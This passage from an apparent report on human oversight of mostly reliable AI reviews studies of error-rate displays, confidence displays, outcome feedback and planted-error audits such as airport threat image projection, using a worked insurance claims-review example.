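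The abstract lists this chart among the kinds of support that significantly improved accuracy, but the results section reports p = 0.092 for the improvement and more fairly describes it as borderline. The study also had no group that got a third try with nothing added, so even a real gain might have come from thinking about the meals again.

Chen and colleagues also report that the chart significantly increased "engagement" (p = 0.009). They don't define the term clearly, but it seems to mean the share of answers that people changed. For the step from first to second choice, the engagement figures average 0.174 across the six groups, and the pooled results show that people changed 375 of the 2,160 answers, or 17.4%.

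That is a poor measure of checking, because 294 of those 375 changes (78%) were switches to the answer the AI had suggested. It counts a participant who simply gave in to the AI as engaged, but not one who compared both meals carefully and kept their original answer. The chart group's figure also fell when the chart appeared, from 0.456 to 0.394, though the paper describes the change as a rise. The p-value means only that the difference was unlikely to be chance. The 0.456 is also strange, since the other five groups had figures between 0.07 and 0.18 at the same step, and the paper does not explain the gap.

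The important cases for oversight are those where the AI was wrong, and participants did badly on these before they had any extra support. The AI suggested the wrong meal 203 times after a participant had chosen correctly alone, and in 94 of those cases (46%) the participant switched to the wrong meal. The chart did not help. Chen and colleagues compared how often people followed the AI when it was right with how often they did so when it was wrong, and this balance was slightly worse with the chart, though not significantly. They write that people who saw the chart still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

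The incentive argument may explain this. Over the whole experiment, the AI was right on 77.5% of questions, and participants choosing alone were right on 64.6%. A typical chart would have shown people that the AI was doing better than they were, which is a good reason to follow it if they couldn't tell which of its answers were wrong. The chart did not break down the AI's record by type of meal, so it could not help them identify those answers.

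The chart's effect on people's trust in the AI is less clear, because the paper's text and one of its tables conflict on whether trust fell significantly. The experiment involved only 18 people in one session, and nobody measured how closely they looked at the meals. It gives little support to the idea that a running record makes people check more, but it is too small and too muddled to rule the idea out.

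### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Stating the error rate once, before work starts, is simpler than running a dashboard. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested both this and a general warning without a number. Participants played clinicians and classified invented tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples, and then they classified 25 more without it.

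The AI was wrong on ten of the 60 samples, an overall error rate of about 17%. All ten had the same recognisable mix of cells (40% dark and 60% light in the first experiment, the reverse in the other two), and the AI was wrong on every sample with that mix. This is a more extreme version of the pattern in the foreign claims.

In the first experiment, 175 university students each read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, read that 80% were correct, or saw no figure. At the end, they estimated the AI's error rate.

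| What participants read | Errors on the critical samples, with AI | Errors on the critical samples, afterwards without AI | Their estimate of the AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% | 22% |

The evidence for the order of the groups is weaker than the table makes it look. The only significant difference between groups was between the "20% wrong" group and the group with no figure, in the second half of the work with the AI. The two groups that read a figure did not differ significantly, so the data don't really support the paper's advice to emphasise errors rather than accuracy. Vicente and Matute describe earlier experiments in which Kim and Song also found no difference between the two wordings, though people accepted fewer of the AI's suggestions after reading either figure than after reading none.

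The last column shows that the students who read no figure came closest to the true error rate, yet they also followed the bad advice most often. They had a decent estimate of $p$ by the end, so they were not simply unaware of how often the AI failed. The estimate did not help them enough on the samples where the AI's advice was wrong. Reading a figure seems to have made students more careful in general, since those who read one went on to overestimate the AI's error rate.

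People can learn about an AI's accuracy from what they are told and from what they see. Vicente and Matute cite Yin and colleagues (2019), among others, for the observation that users tend to regard a model as reliable once its accuracy passes about 80%. In this experiment, people could judge the AI's accuracy well from what they saw, because the task was easy and the mistakes were visible to anyone who looked. Errors are harder to see in ordinary review work. A claims reviewer who catches 60% of the errors made by an AI that is wrong 2% of the time will notice errors in only 1.2% of decisions, so the AI will seem more accurate than it is. Telling reviewers the error rate found by an independent audit would at least correct that impression.

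The second experiment tested a warning without a number. Half of its 198 participants read that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased or make mistaken recommendations, and the other half didn't. With the AI's help, participants who read the warning got about 17% of the critical samples wrong, compared with about 30% for those who didn't. The warning looked like an easy and effective intervention.

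The benefit mostly disappeared when Vicente and Matute repeated the experiment with 243 new participants. While using the AI, people who had read the warning got 32% of the critical samples wrong, compared with 35% for people who hadn't read it, and the difference was not significant. A third group did the same task without AI and got 4% wrong. So even with a warning, people using the AI made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people working alone.

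The warning may have helped more afterwards, when the AI was off. People who had read it then got 15% of the critical samples wrong, compared with 24% for those who had not and 6% for those who had never had the AI. The difference between 15% and 24% was not significant when Vicente and Matute compared the two groups directly. They conclude that a warning protects people from picking up an AI's bias because the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI, while the warned group did not. This is weaker evidence, since one of those comparisons could easily be significant and the other not, even if the warned and unwarned groups differed little from each other.

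None of the three experiments measured how much people checked the AI's advice. The sample and the advice appeared on the screen together, and the researchers recorded only the answer, so we cannot tell whether the people who avoided the AI's mistakes had looked longer or had just become more willing to disagree. The second and third experiments took about 14 and 13 minutes. If the effect of a message is this uncertain after a few minutes, it would be surprising if a message read during training still had an effect months later.

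The warnings did not seem to make people reject good advice. In the first experiment, the groups made similar numbers of errors on the samples where the AI was right. That may not hold everywhere. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people trusted a fair model less when it came with a warning about bias.

### Confidence shown case by case

An overall error rate is the same for every case on the reviewer's list, but many AI systems can also produce a confidence figure for each output. In principle, this is the finest breakdown possible, because it estimates $p$ for each case. With a threshold of 2.5%, the claims reviewer would check any decision with a confidence figure below 97.5%.

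For this to work, the confidence figures have to be accurate, so that about 3% of the outputs marked "97%" are wrong. They also have to be accurate at the top of the scale, where a mostly reliable system's outputs will fall. A label such as "high confidence" that covers everything above 90% would be useless to this reviewer, who needs to tell 97% from 99%. And no confidence display will flag the wrong outputs to which the AI assigns high confidence.

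Only one experiment in this section, a trial with pharmacists, directly measured how people checked. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used webcams to track where 30 pharmacists looked as they compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images of the correct drug. Each pharmacist did 100 comparisons without AI and 100 with it. Half got plain AI advice, which showed whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also got a small histogram of 50 AI predictions, with a single tall peak when the AI's confidence was high and a flat spread when it was low.

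Pharmacists looked at the filled bottle for a median of 0.80 seconds both with and without plain AI advice. With the histogram, the median rose to 0.92 seconds, and the average number of separate looks at the bottle rose from 4.4 without AI to 5.1. Time spent looking at the reference image hardly changed in either group.

Tsai and colleagues treat the extra looking as a burden on the pharmacists and suggest simplifying the display. For oversight, though, it could be desirable, since the pharmacists were going back to the evidence instead of settling for the AI's opinion. Which view is right depends on whether the extra looks caught errors. According to the paper's summary of results published separately, the histogram protected pharmacists against approving a misfilled bottle on bad advice, whereas bad recommendations given as plain advice lowered their accuracy. That is encouraging, but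 according to the same summary, pharmacists also decided faster with the histogram, which is hard to reconcile with their looking at the bottle for longer.

Where pharmacists looked last before deciding is less reassuring. It was the filled bottle in 66% of trials without AI, 48% with plain advice and 24% with the histogram. In half of the histogram trials, it was the histogram. Eye movements alone can't show whether the pharmacists were confirming a judgement they had already made from the pills or letting the AI's certainty settle the matter.

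Pharmacists also looked at the bottle for longer when the AI's advice was wrong (1.30 seconds, compared with 0.81 when it was right). This suggests they noticed a problem, but the AI may also make more mistakes on pills that are hard for anyone to identify.

Each kind of advice went to a separate group of 15 people, and the statistical tests appear to treat every trial as an independent observation, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The researchers also deliberately included extra AI errors, so the AI was wrong in 21% of trials instead of its usual 1.5% or so. In the study, a flat histogram often signaled a real problem. In a normal week at a pharmacy, most bottles would be fine whatever the histogram looked like, and pharmacists might learn to ignore it. The study took place in a single visit.

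Chen and colleagues' experiment is also evidence for case-by-case figures. Another group saw the AI's confidence in each suggestion next to an estimate of the participant's own chance of being right. Accuracy rose significantly (p = 0.004), and people became better at following the AI when it was right and resisting it when it was wrong. This group did better on both measures than the group shown the bar chart. However, a language model produced the estimate of the participant's chances, and the researchers had included the correct answer in its prompt. Participants could therefore have taken a low number as a hint that the tempting meal was the wrong one. An organisation could not give reviewers such a hint in real work, because nobody knows the correct answer yet.

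A number attached to a single case can also distort how people judge it. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to grade the same student-style paper alongside a report from a fictitious AI-text detector. The report put the paper's AI content at either 7% or 87%, and for half of the teachers it also highlighted four ordinary sentences in red, with wording to match. The experiment shows that such a figure can strongly influence a judgement, but it doesn't test an error display, because the "warnings" were about the student and not the detector's reliability.

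Teachers gave the paper an average of 73 out of 100 with a 7% report and no highlighting, 61 with an 87% report and no highlighting, and 52 with an 87% report and red highlighting. Some of the drop might be principled, since a teacher may think AI-written work deserves less credit for originality. But teachers also rated the paper's logical structure lower (4.5 out of 7 in the first group and 2.9 in the last), even though the structure was identical. Du and colleagues measured grades and stated intentions after a single reading, but not whether anyone read the paper more carefully.

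If reviewers respond to risk labels in the same way, a display that marks foreign claims in red could lead them to reject more of those claims without examining them more closely. Since 89% of the AI's decisions on foreign claims are right, most of the additional rejections would be wrong. A safer display might list which documents to open without suggesting that the decision is wrong, though none of these experiments tested one.

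### When the error rate changes

None of the four studies followed anyone beyond a single session, so they cannot show whether an error display slows a decline that takes months. It may not, because reviewers may eventually stop looking at a dashboard that shows 2% every week. In the 1993 flight simulation, people monitored automation poorly when its reliability was constant.

An error-rate display is probably most useful when the rate changes. If the claims AI's error rate rose from 2% back to 5%, checking every claim would be worthwhile again. How soon a dashboard could show this depends on how many decisions the insurer audits. Suppose it audits 100 randomly chosen decisions a week and raises an alarm at five or more errors. At a true error rate of 2%, the alarm would go off in about 5% of weeks. At 5%, it would go off in only about 56% of weeks, so the insurer could easily miss the change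 for a week or two. With 400 audited decisions and an alarm at 14 errors, it would catch the change in more than 90% of weeks, with a false alarm in about 3% of normal ones. Auditing 400 decisions a week would be unreasonable for a single reviewer who handles 1,000, but for a department of ten such reviewers it is 4% of the work.

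## Telling reviewers afterwards whether the AI was right

A reviewer who sees an error rate of 2% on a dashboard doesn't know which decisions were wrong or whether they caught the errors. Outcome feedback can supply both. Suppose an auditor tells the claims reviewer that the AI wrongly refused a claim and that the reviewer approved the refusal. The reviewer reopens the file and finds that the AI treated a foreign hospital's invoices as duplicates because the hospital bills each night separately. After two or three such cases, the reviewer knows to open the invoices for any hospital stay abroad.

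An average can reveal a pattern like this only if somebody has already put the right category on the dashboard. Accuracy figures from one dataset are also unreliable when an AI meets data unlike it, as He, Bharos and Gadiraju note in *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems*. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, cite earlier research in which feedback on individual tasks helped people understand when a model was likely to err.

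But most feedback about a reliable AI would be good news. With the claims reviewer at their best after the update, an auditor who scored all 200 decisions every day would report that the AI and the reviewer were both right on about 192. The reviewer would hear of a missed error less than once a day on average. So the value of outcome feedback depends heavily on what people do after a long run of confirmations.

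### Five conversations with an AI adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. The questions were tricky, and students in the first two experiments got only about half of them right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. Some participants in the fourth experiment had a human adviser. Everyone else had an AI assistant, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

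Over the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often participants ended up with the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation, for each record in the first four. "Feedback" means participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
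|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (participants unsure of their answer) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second (participants unsure of their answer) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third (participants sure, and right) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third (participants sure, and right) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Fourth (participants mostly sure) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The third experiment gives the best comparison because it randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Participants could tell the good assistant from the bad one only when they got feedback. With feedback, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 67% of participants, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance.

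The third experiment also comes closest to testing whether people catch errors. On the last question, the assistant was always wrong, while participants had started with the right answer and were about 95% sure of it. Anyone who kept their answer had in effect caught an error. Feedback raised the share of participants who kept their answer from 52% to 79% when the assistant had a bad record, but lowered it from 62% to 33% when the assistant had a perfect one.

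When the assistant had a perfect record, feedback made people more likely to accept its first mistake: 67% did so with feedback and 38% without. The researchers did not test this difference directly, but with about 50 people in each group it is unlikely to be chance. In the first two experiments, where participants were unsure, the corresponding figures were 95% and 90%, so there was little room for feedback to raise them. Jones and colleagues conclude that people over-rely on AI when they lack timely feedback. That fits a bad AI, but a reviewer of a mostly reliable AI is much closer to the group whose assistant had a perfect record. Participants in that group had just seen the assistant get four hard questions out of four right, which was a good reason to listen to it on the fifth.

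Reliance also began high. In the fourth experiment, the AI won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any record. In the last conversation, it won 90% if it had been right throughout, which was not a significant rise, and 55% if it had been right half the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in such assistants starts high and falls when they see evidence of error. This is slightly too simple, because the assistant argued for the truth more often in the first conversations than in the last. In an exploratory comparison that allowed for this, the AI's share rose from 74% to 90%, so a good record probably adds some trust too.

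Even without feedback, people noticed some errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, they sided with the always-wrong assistant in 53% of disagreements, compared with 83% for the always-right one. But by the fifth conversation, the two were equally persuasive. Participants apparently resisted particular claims that seemed wrong without concluding that the assistant was unreliable. Feedback may help partly by confirming suspicions that people already have.

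These percentages may not hold for AI review. Each person had five short conversations in one session, with no reward for accuracy, and most participants were students. The researchers tested records of 100%, 50% and 0%, none of which resembles an AI that is right 98% of the time. Most importantly, they measured persuasion. Participants had no invoices to open and were not allowed to look anything up, so the experiments can't show whether feedback makes people check more.

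### Learning when to doubt the AI

Feedback would be more useful for oversight if it taught people which outputs to doubt than if it raised or lowered their trust in the AI overall. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to interpret an AI's misleading confidence figures.

In one experiment, 200 people watched one-second animations of coloured dots over 50 trials. After each animation, an AI reported which colour had more dots and how confident it was. The participant judged whether the AI was right, then immediately found out whether it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only clue. The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four patterns of confidence.

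| Confidence figures | Typical figure when the AI was right | Typical figure when it was wrong | People's accuracy, first ten trials | People's accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People who saw the standard figures spotted 52% of the AI's errors in the first ten trials and 82% in the last ten, while the share of its correct answers they wrongly rejected fell from 28% to 10%. (Li and Steyvers call accepting a right answer a "hit" and accepting a wrong one a "false alarm".) These rates imply that d′ rose from about 0.6 to 2.2, so participants had learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, not just become more suspicious. People who saw figures that were too high spotted 38% of errors at first and 81% by the end.

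People had much more trouble when the confidence figures were reversed. They started out assuming that a more confident AI was more likely to be right, and 44% of this group never got beyond 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Experience seems to help people adjust for an AI that is consistently overconfident or underconfident, but it is less reliable when they have to abandon a basic assumption.

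Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. If $q$ is the AI's stated confidence and $v$ is the person's own estimate of the chance that the AI is right, then

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI and $w$ is the weight they give to its confidence figure. After each result, the person shifts $b$ by a fraction of their surprise, which is 1 − $v$ if the AI was right and −$v$ if it was wrong. They adjust $w$ in a similar way. If someone is 90% sure that the AI is right ($v$ = 0.9), their surprise is 0.1 when it is and −0.9 when it isn't. At equal learning rates, one failure therefore shifts their general trust nine times as much as one success. The model matched 75% of people's individual judgements.

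This suggests a problem for reviewers of reliable systems, because errors are the most informative results and these reviewers rarely see one. Participants saw the AI fail about 25 times in nine minutes. At an error rate of 2%, 25 errors would take about 1,250 decisions. If an auditor re-examines 40 of a reviewer's decisions a week, the reviewer will need roughly 31 weeks to learn of that many errors. The experiment also gave participants nothing to check. It shows that people can learn to interpret a signal from an AI, which might help them decide where to look.

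Feedback sometimes seems not to change what people believe. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who each made 30 decisions with AI help, on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After every decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the rating did not change.

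On average, people changed their ratings by about half as much as a benchmark based on Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence) implied. The average was this low because many ratings did not change at all after a result. A smaller number did change, and those moved about 95% as far as the benchmark implied.

Biswas and colleagues caution that this does not prove inertia, because people may round their answers or not bother to move a slider slightly. The benchmark also often calls for only small changes. Someone whose belief of 80% carries as much weight as ten past results should move to about 82% after one success and 73% after one failure, and many people would not report a change of two points. People were more likely to change their answers after larger surprises.

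Rounding probably doesn't explain everything, though. People who never changed their ratings in 30 trials started about as far from the AI's true accuracy as everyone else (an average of 29.5 points, compared with 30.5) and got equally surprising feedback. At the end they were still 29.5 points off, while the others were 21.1 points off. An organisation can't assume that reviewers have learned something just because it has sent them results.

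Even if feedback changed what reviewers believe about the AI, it might not change what they do. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants rated the assistant that had always been wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% still took its advice in the last conversation.

### What people go by when nobody tells them

When people get no feedback, they look for substitutes. Lu and Yin asked people recruited online to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. A model gave its own prediction each time, but people never learned whether it was right. People tended to feel confident on the first 20 tasks, and the researchers arranged for the model to agree with the majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. They then measured how far people followed the model on ten further tasks.

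People relied significantly more on the model when it had agreed more often with their confident judgements. This is a reasonable shortcut for someone whose confident judgements are usually right, but it makes people trust a model that shares their mistakes and distrust one that could correct them. If the claims reviewer and the AI both misread the same exclusion clause, each time they agree gives the reviewer another reason to trust the AI. Confidence can also be a poor guide to accuracy. On the tricky questions Jones and colleagues used, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

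In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told people the model's accuracy on the first 20 tasks, either 50% or 80%, before they did the last ten. People's reliance on the model then depended mostly on that figure and no longer on their agreement with the model. This supports giving reviewers at least the model's average accuracy when case-by-case results are unavailable, although Lu and Yin point out that people may then ignore useful information in their agreements and disagreements with the model.

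*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that people's trust in a model was affected by both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed, and that the effect of the stated figure could change depending on what they observed. A reviewer who has just heard about three bad refusals may give little weight to a dashboard that shows a 2% error rate.

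### Losing too much trust

Seeing errors can also put people off good advice. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could rely on a statistical model or on human forecasts. In one, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well past business students had done relative to their classmates. Some first had 15 practice rounds, each showing the real result along with the model's forecast, their own or both, while others had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students.

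The model was better than the human forecasters in all five studies. Yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues propose that this is because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

If the claims reviewer reacted like this, outcome feedback could make the oversight worse. Suppose the reviewer hears about a few bad refusals and starts rejecting more readily, so $h$ rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and $f$ from 0.02 to 0.05. Their d′ is still about 2.9. With 4 wrong decisions and 196 correct ones a day, they catch 0.4 more errors but wrongly reject 5.9 more correct decisions. At the earlier costs of €100 for a missed error and €10 for a wrongful rejection, the change saves €40 a day in missed errors but adds €59 a day in wrongful rejections.

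This risk is probably smaller for reviewers than the business-school study suggests. Participants repeatedly saw the model err because a forecast of a student's exact rank is nearly always off by some amount, whereas a claims reviewer would mostly see the AI get cases right. Participants also had to choose between relying on the model entirely and not using it at all. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Reviewers usually have this control, since they can correct one output and accept the next.

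However, correcting a system may make people think less of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants who gave a system corrective feedback had a lower opinion of its accuracy than participants who didn't, regardless of how its accuracy actually changed. The study measured impressions and trust, so it doesn't show whether they would have rejected more good outputs.

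More recent evidence about conversational AI is mixed. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after being right half the time. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%. Jones and colleagues interpret this as AI gaining more from a good record, but it could also mean that people punish an AI's errors more harshly, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict. People didn't shun the AI even after it had been wrong half the time, as it still persuaded them about as often as a human did. The comparison is also a poor test of attitudes to machines, because 53% of the people with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI.

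Together, the experiments suggest that over-reliance is a bigger danger than under-reliance when an AI is fluent and usually right. An organisation can guard against both by telling reviewers when the AI was right as well as when it was wrong, and by recording $f$ along with $h$ once the feedback starts.

### Late, costly and selective answers

In all the experiments with case-by-case feedback, people learned the correct answer within moments. At an insurer, however, a claimant might win an appeal three months after the reviewer approved the refusal. By then the reviewer has judged some 12,000 other claims and is unlikely to remember why this one looked fine. The insurer may also have updated the AI, so the feedback may concern a fault that no longer exists. Li and Steyvers expect delayed results to be harder to learn from, but they did not test this.

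The result may be ambiguous as well. Jones and colleagues point out that real outcomes often depend on many things besides the advice. If the claimant won because they sent in a document that was missing from the original file, the refusal may have been correct on the evidence at the time. A reviewer told only that "the AI was wrong" would learn to distrust a sound decision. In other cases, no one can find out whether the AI was right. Lu and Yin give the example of a college that rejects an applicant and so never learns how that student would have done.

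Another problem is that people often learn the truth only about cases that somebody chose to examine. Suppose the insurer rechecks only the AI decisions that the reviewer rejected. The reviewer would hear nothing about the errors they missed. After the update, wrongful rejections outnumber real catches, so this feedback would also encourage the reviewer to reject less. Yet they should keep rejecting as before, because at the costs above, a day's rejections save €320 and waste €39.

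Feedback from appeals would bias reviewers differently, because they would hear about wrongful refusals but never about wrongful payments. They might become very good at catching the first kind of error but miss the second.

A random audit avoids this bias, but it is an expensive way to find the cases reviewers would learn most from. If an auditor re-examines 40 random decisions a week for each reviewer, the sample will contain about 0.8 AI errors on average, and a reviewer with a hit rate of 0.80 will have missed 0.16 of an error. That is about one missed error every six weeks, and at €10 per audit, each one costs €2,500 to find.

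The auditor could concentrate on types of claim where the AI often fails. If it gets 11% of claims for treatment abroad wrong, 40 audits of those claims will turn up 4.4 errors a week, including 0.9 that the reviewer missed, at about €455 each. The reviewer needs to know how the auditor chose the cases, or they may think that the AI is wrong 11% of the time on everything. Some audits should remain random in case the AI starts failing on a type of claim that nobody suspected. (Organisations can get instant and unambiguous results by planting artificial errors, but these may differ from the AI's real ones.)

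### When the feedback stops

Because audits are expensive, an insurer might want to give reviewers a few months of intensive feedback and then stop. None of these experiments tested whether the benefit would last. Jones and colleagues measured reliance in the conversation right after the last piece of feedback. Participants in the studies by Li and Steyvers and by Biswas and colleagues got feedback on every trial. The admissions officers in the 2015 study made their last ten forecasts without feedback, but they had already committed to using either the model or their own judgement, so we can't tell from these forecasts whether their aversion wore off.

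The learning model doesn't answer the question either. In the model, people's trust changes only when a result arrives, so what they have learned stays fixed once results stop. This is a simplifying assumption rather than a finding, and Li and Steyvers say they did not explore decay.

The closest evidence comes from the laboratory baggage-screening task, where short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection during the long stretches without feedback. The effect therefore lasted at least briefly after each burst. But the experiment doesn't show how long it lasts, because the bursts were repeated, or what feedback does alone, because the bursts also made targets more common.

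The benefit of feedback will probably fade somewhat once it stops, because reviewers rarely find out what they missed in ordinary work. What they learned can also go out of date, even if they remember it perfectly. After the next update, a reviewer may still open every foreign hospital invoice to catch an error the AI no longer makes, with no way of finding out what it now gets wrong.

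## Planting known errors in the work

Random audits are a slow way to find out what a reviewer misses. An organisation can find out faster by putting known errors into the work. The insurer might take a refusal that an auditor found to be wrong last year, change the names and dates, and slip it in among today's 200 decisions. Because the insurer already knows the right answer, it can tell the reviewer within seconds whether they caught the error.

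In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to at least 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent wrote that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to help industrial inspectors and people monitoring radar. Much of the evidence comes from airports, which have planted pictures of weapons in X-ray images of passengers' bags for more than 20 years.

### How threat image projection works

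Airports call the technique threat image projection, or TIP. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, and Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe the version for cabin baggage, which works like this:

1. The X-ray machine's software selects a small share of bags at random, usually 1% to 4%, and picks a threat from a stored library of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items.
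2. It merges the picture of the threat with the live X-ray image of the bag, at a random position.
3. The screener has a limited time to press a button if they suspect a threat.
4. A message appears at once. It reports a hit if the screener found the plant, a miss if time ran out, and a "non-TIP alarm" if the screener pressed the button on a bag without a plant.
5. The software stores the response under the screener's login.
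6. After a hit, the plant disappears and the screener examines the same bag again, since it could also contain a real weapon. After a non-TIP alarm, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.

The non-TIP alarm is easy to misread, because it means only that the software had not added anything to the bag. A screener who has found a real gun gets the same message as one who has stopped a harmless hairdryer, so the message gives no feedback on whether the screener judged the bag's real contents correctly. Buser and colleagues also mention a worry that screeners may take it to mean the bag is safe.

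Screeners of checked luggage often work away from the passengers, so the machine can show them an image of an entire fictional bag. Some of these bags are harmless, which lets the airport measure false alarms as well as hits.

Somebody has to control the settings of a system that plants errors, and whoever does can also change the screeners' scores. According to Rapiscan's *Threat Image Projection* (TIP), a manufacturer's description of its system, a supervisor can change how often planted threats appear, how long screeners have to respond and which threats the library contains. In an audit of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Stefani (1999) recorded that the agency had agreed to issue procedures for TIP and establish controls over its use.

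### Three effects in one system

Planting known errors makes errors less rare, makes feedback frequent, and gives the organisation a record of each person's performance. Airports want all three effects. In *Threat Image Projection*, the US Transportation Security Administration gives attentiveness, individual evaluation and better training as reasons for planting. But the three effects work in different ways, and an organisation might need only one of them.

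Suppose the insurer plants 6 wrong decisions a day among the claims reviewer's 200, of which 4 are already wrong. The reviewer then sees 206 decisions with 10 errors, so the share of errors rises from 2% to about 4.9%, almost exactly the rate at launch. Because of the low-prevalence effect, the reviewer should miss a smaller share of the errors, though perhaps not much smaller, since 4.9% is still low by laboratory standards. The insurer would need 24 plants a day to reach 12.5%, and 192 to reach 50%, which would nearly double the reviewer's workload. Airports face the same limit, since even with plants in 1% to 4% of bags, screeners see targets at about the rate that produced the most misses in the laboratory.

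The change in feedback is much larger. A reviewer with a hit rate of 0.80 would miss an average of 1.2 of the six plants each day and hear about it immediately, whereas random audits of 40 decisions a week would turn up one missed error about every six weeks. However, the feedback covers only the plants, so a reviewer who catches all six but misses all four real errors will receive only positive feedback.

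If a reviewer minds missing planted errors, recording those misses gives them a personal reason to check, even if they feel only a tenth of the loss from a missed real error. If 206 decisions include six planted errors and four real ones, and the reviewer's hit rate is 0.80, checking every decision becomes worthwhile for the reviewer once missing a planted error feels as bad as losing about €79. An awkward conversation with a supervisor may or may not feel that bad.

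What the insurer should do depends on which of these effects makes reviewers check. If it is the higher share of errors, the insurer needs to plant many errors but doesn't need to link the results to individual reviewers. If it is the feedback, practice sessions away from live claims might work just as well. If reviewers check because they are being scored, a few planted errors could be enough, as long as they care about the score.

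### What the airport studies compared

The FAA had a theory of why TIP should work before it had results. Fobes and McAnulty (1995) drew up an early test plan, *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System*. Cormier and Fobes (1996) drew up another, *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, for machines that scan checked bags for explosives. They predicted that screeners who never saw a threat in normal work would forget the steps of a careful examination. Screeners would also grow reluctant to report threats, because nearly every report would be a false alarm with unpleasant consequences. (The claims reviewer is in a milder version of this position after the update.) Planted threats would give screeners practice and a reason to report.

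Their plan did include a comparison of screening with and without TIP. Newly trained screeners would take a test away from the job, work for eight hours without TIP, work for two weeks with it, and then take a second test. But no group would work those two weeks without TIP, so any improvement might have come from ordinary experience. The standard for success was also low, since screeners only had to do about as well on the second test as on the first. The plan can't show whether TIP worked, and in June 2000, shortly before TIP arrived at US checkpoints, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) was still reporting FAA officials' hopes that it would make screeners more diligent.

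The plan also ran into a problem that affects all research on TIP. An airport uses the plants to measure its screeners' hit rate, so it can't measure that rate once it removes them. It needs another test, such as a covert test, in which somebody tries to smuggle a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. Covert tests accumulate slowly. The European airport that Buser and colleagues studied had 1,184 usable ones over four years, and screeners passed 79% of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 79% to 84%, an airport would need about 940 tests with TIP on and another 940 with it off.

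That may be why so many studies use the TIP records alone. Meuter and Lacherez used them in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (2016) to find the decline described earlier at high workload (more than 5.4 images a minute). *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a four-month field study in which 22 screeners at a European airport worked for up to an hour at a time. Their hit rate on more than 6,000 plants also fell over a session only when workload was high. Both studies used plants to measure performance. Every screener got them, so we can't tell from the results whether plants make people more alert.

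The evidence on prevalence is better. Buser summarises a 2020 laboratory experiment in which 71 professional screeners took an hour-long test twice, once with threats in one in eight images and once with threats in half of them. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate were both higher when threats were common, which Buser interprets as greater readiness to report a threat, not better recognition. Telling screeners the prevalence beforehand did not produce the full effect, which developed over the first 20 minutes as they worked through the images. For the prevalence effect, then, announcing planted errors probably can't replace actually planting them.

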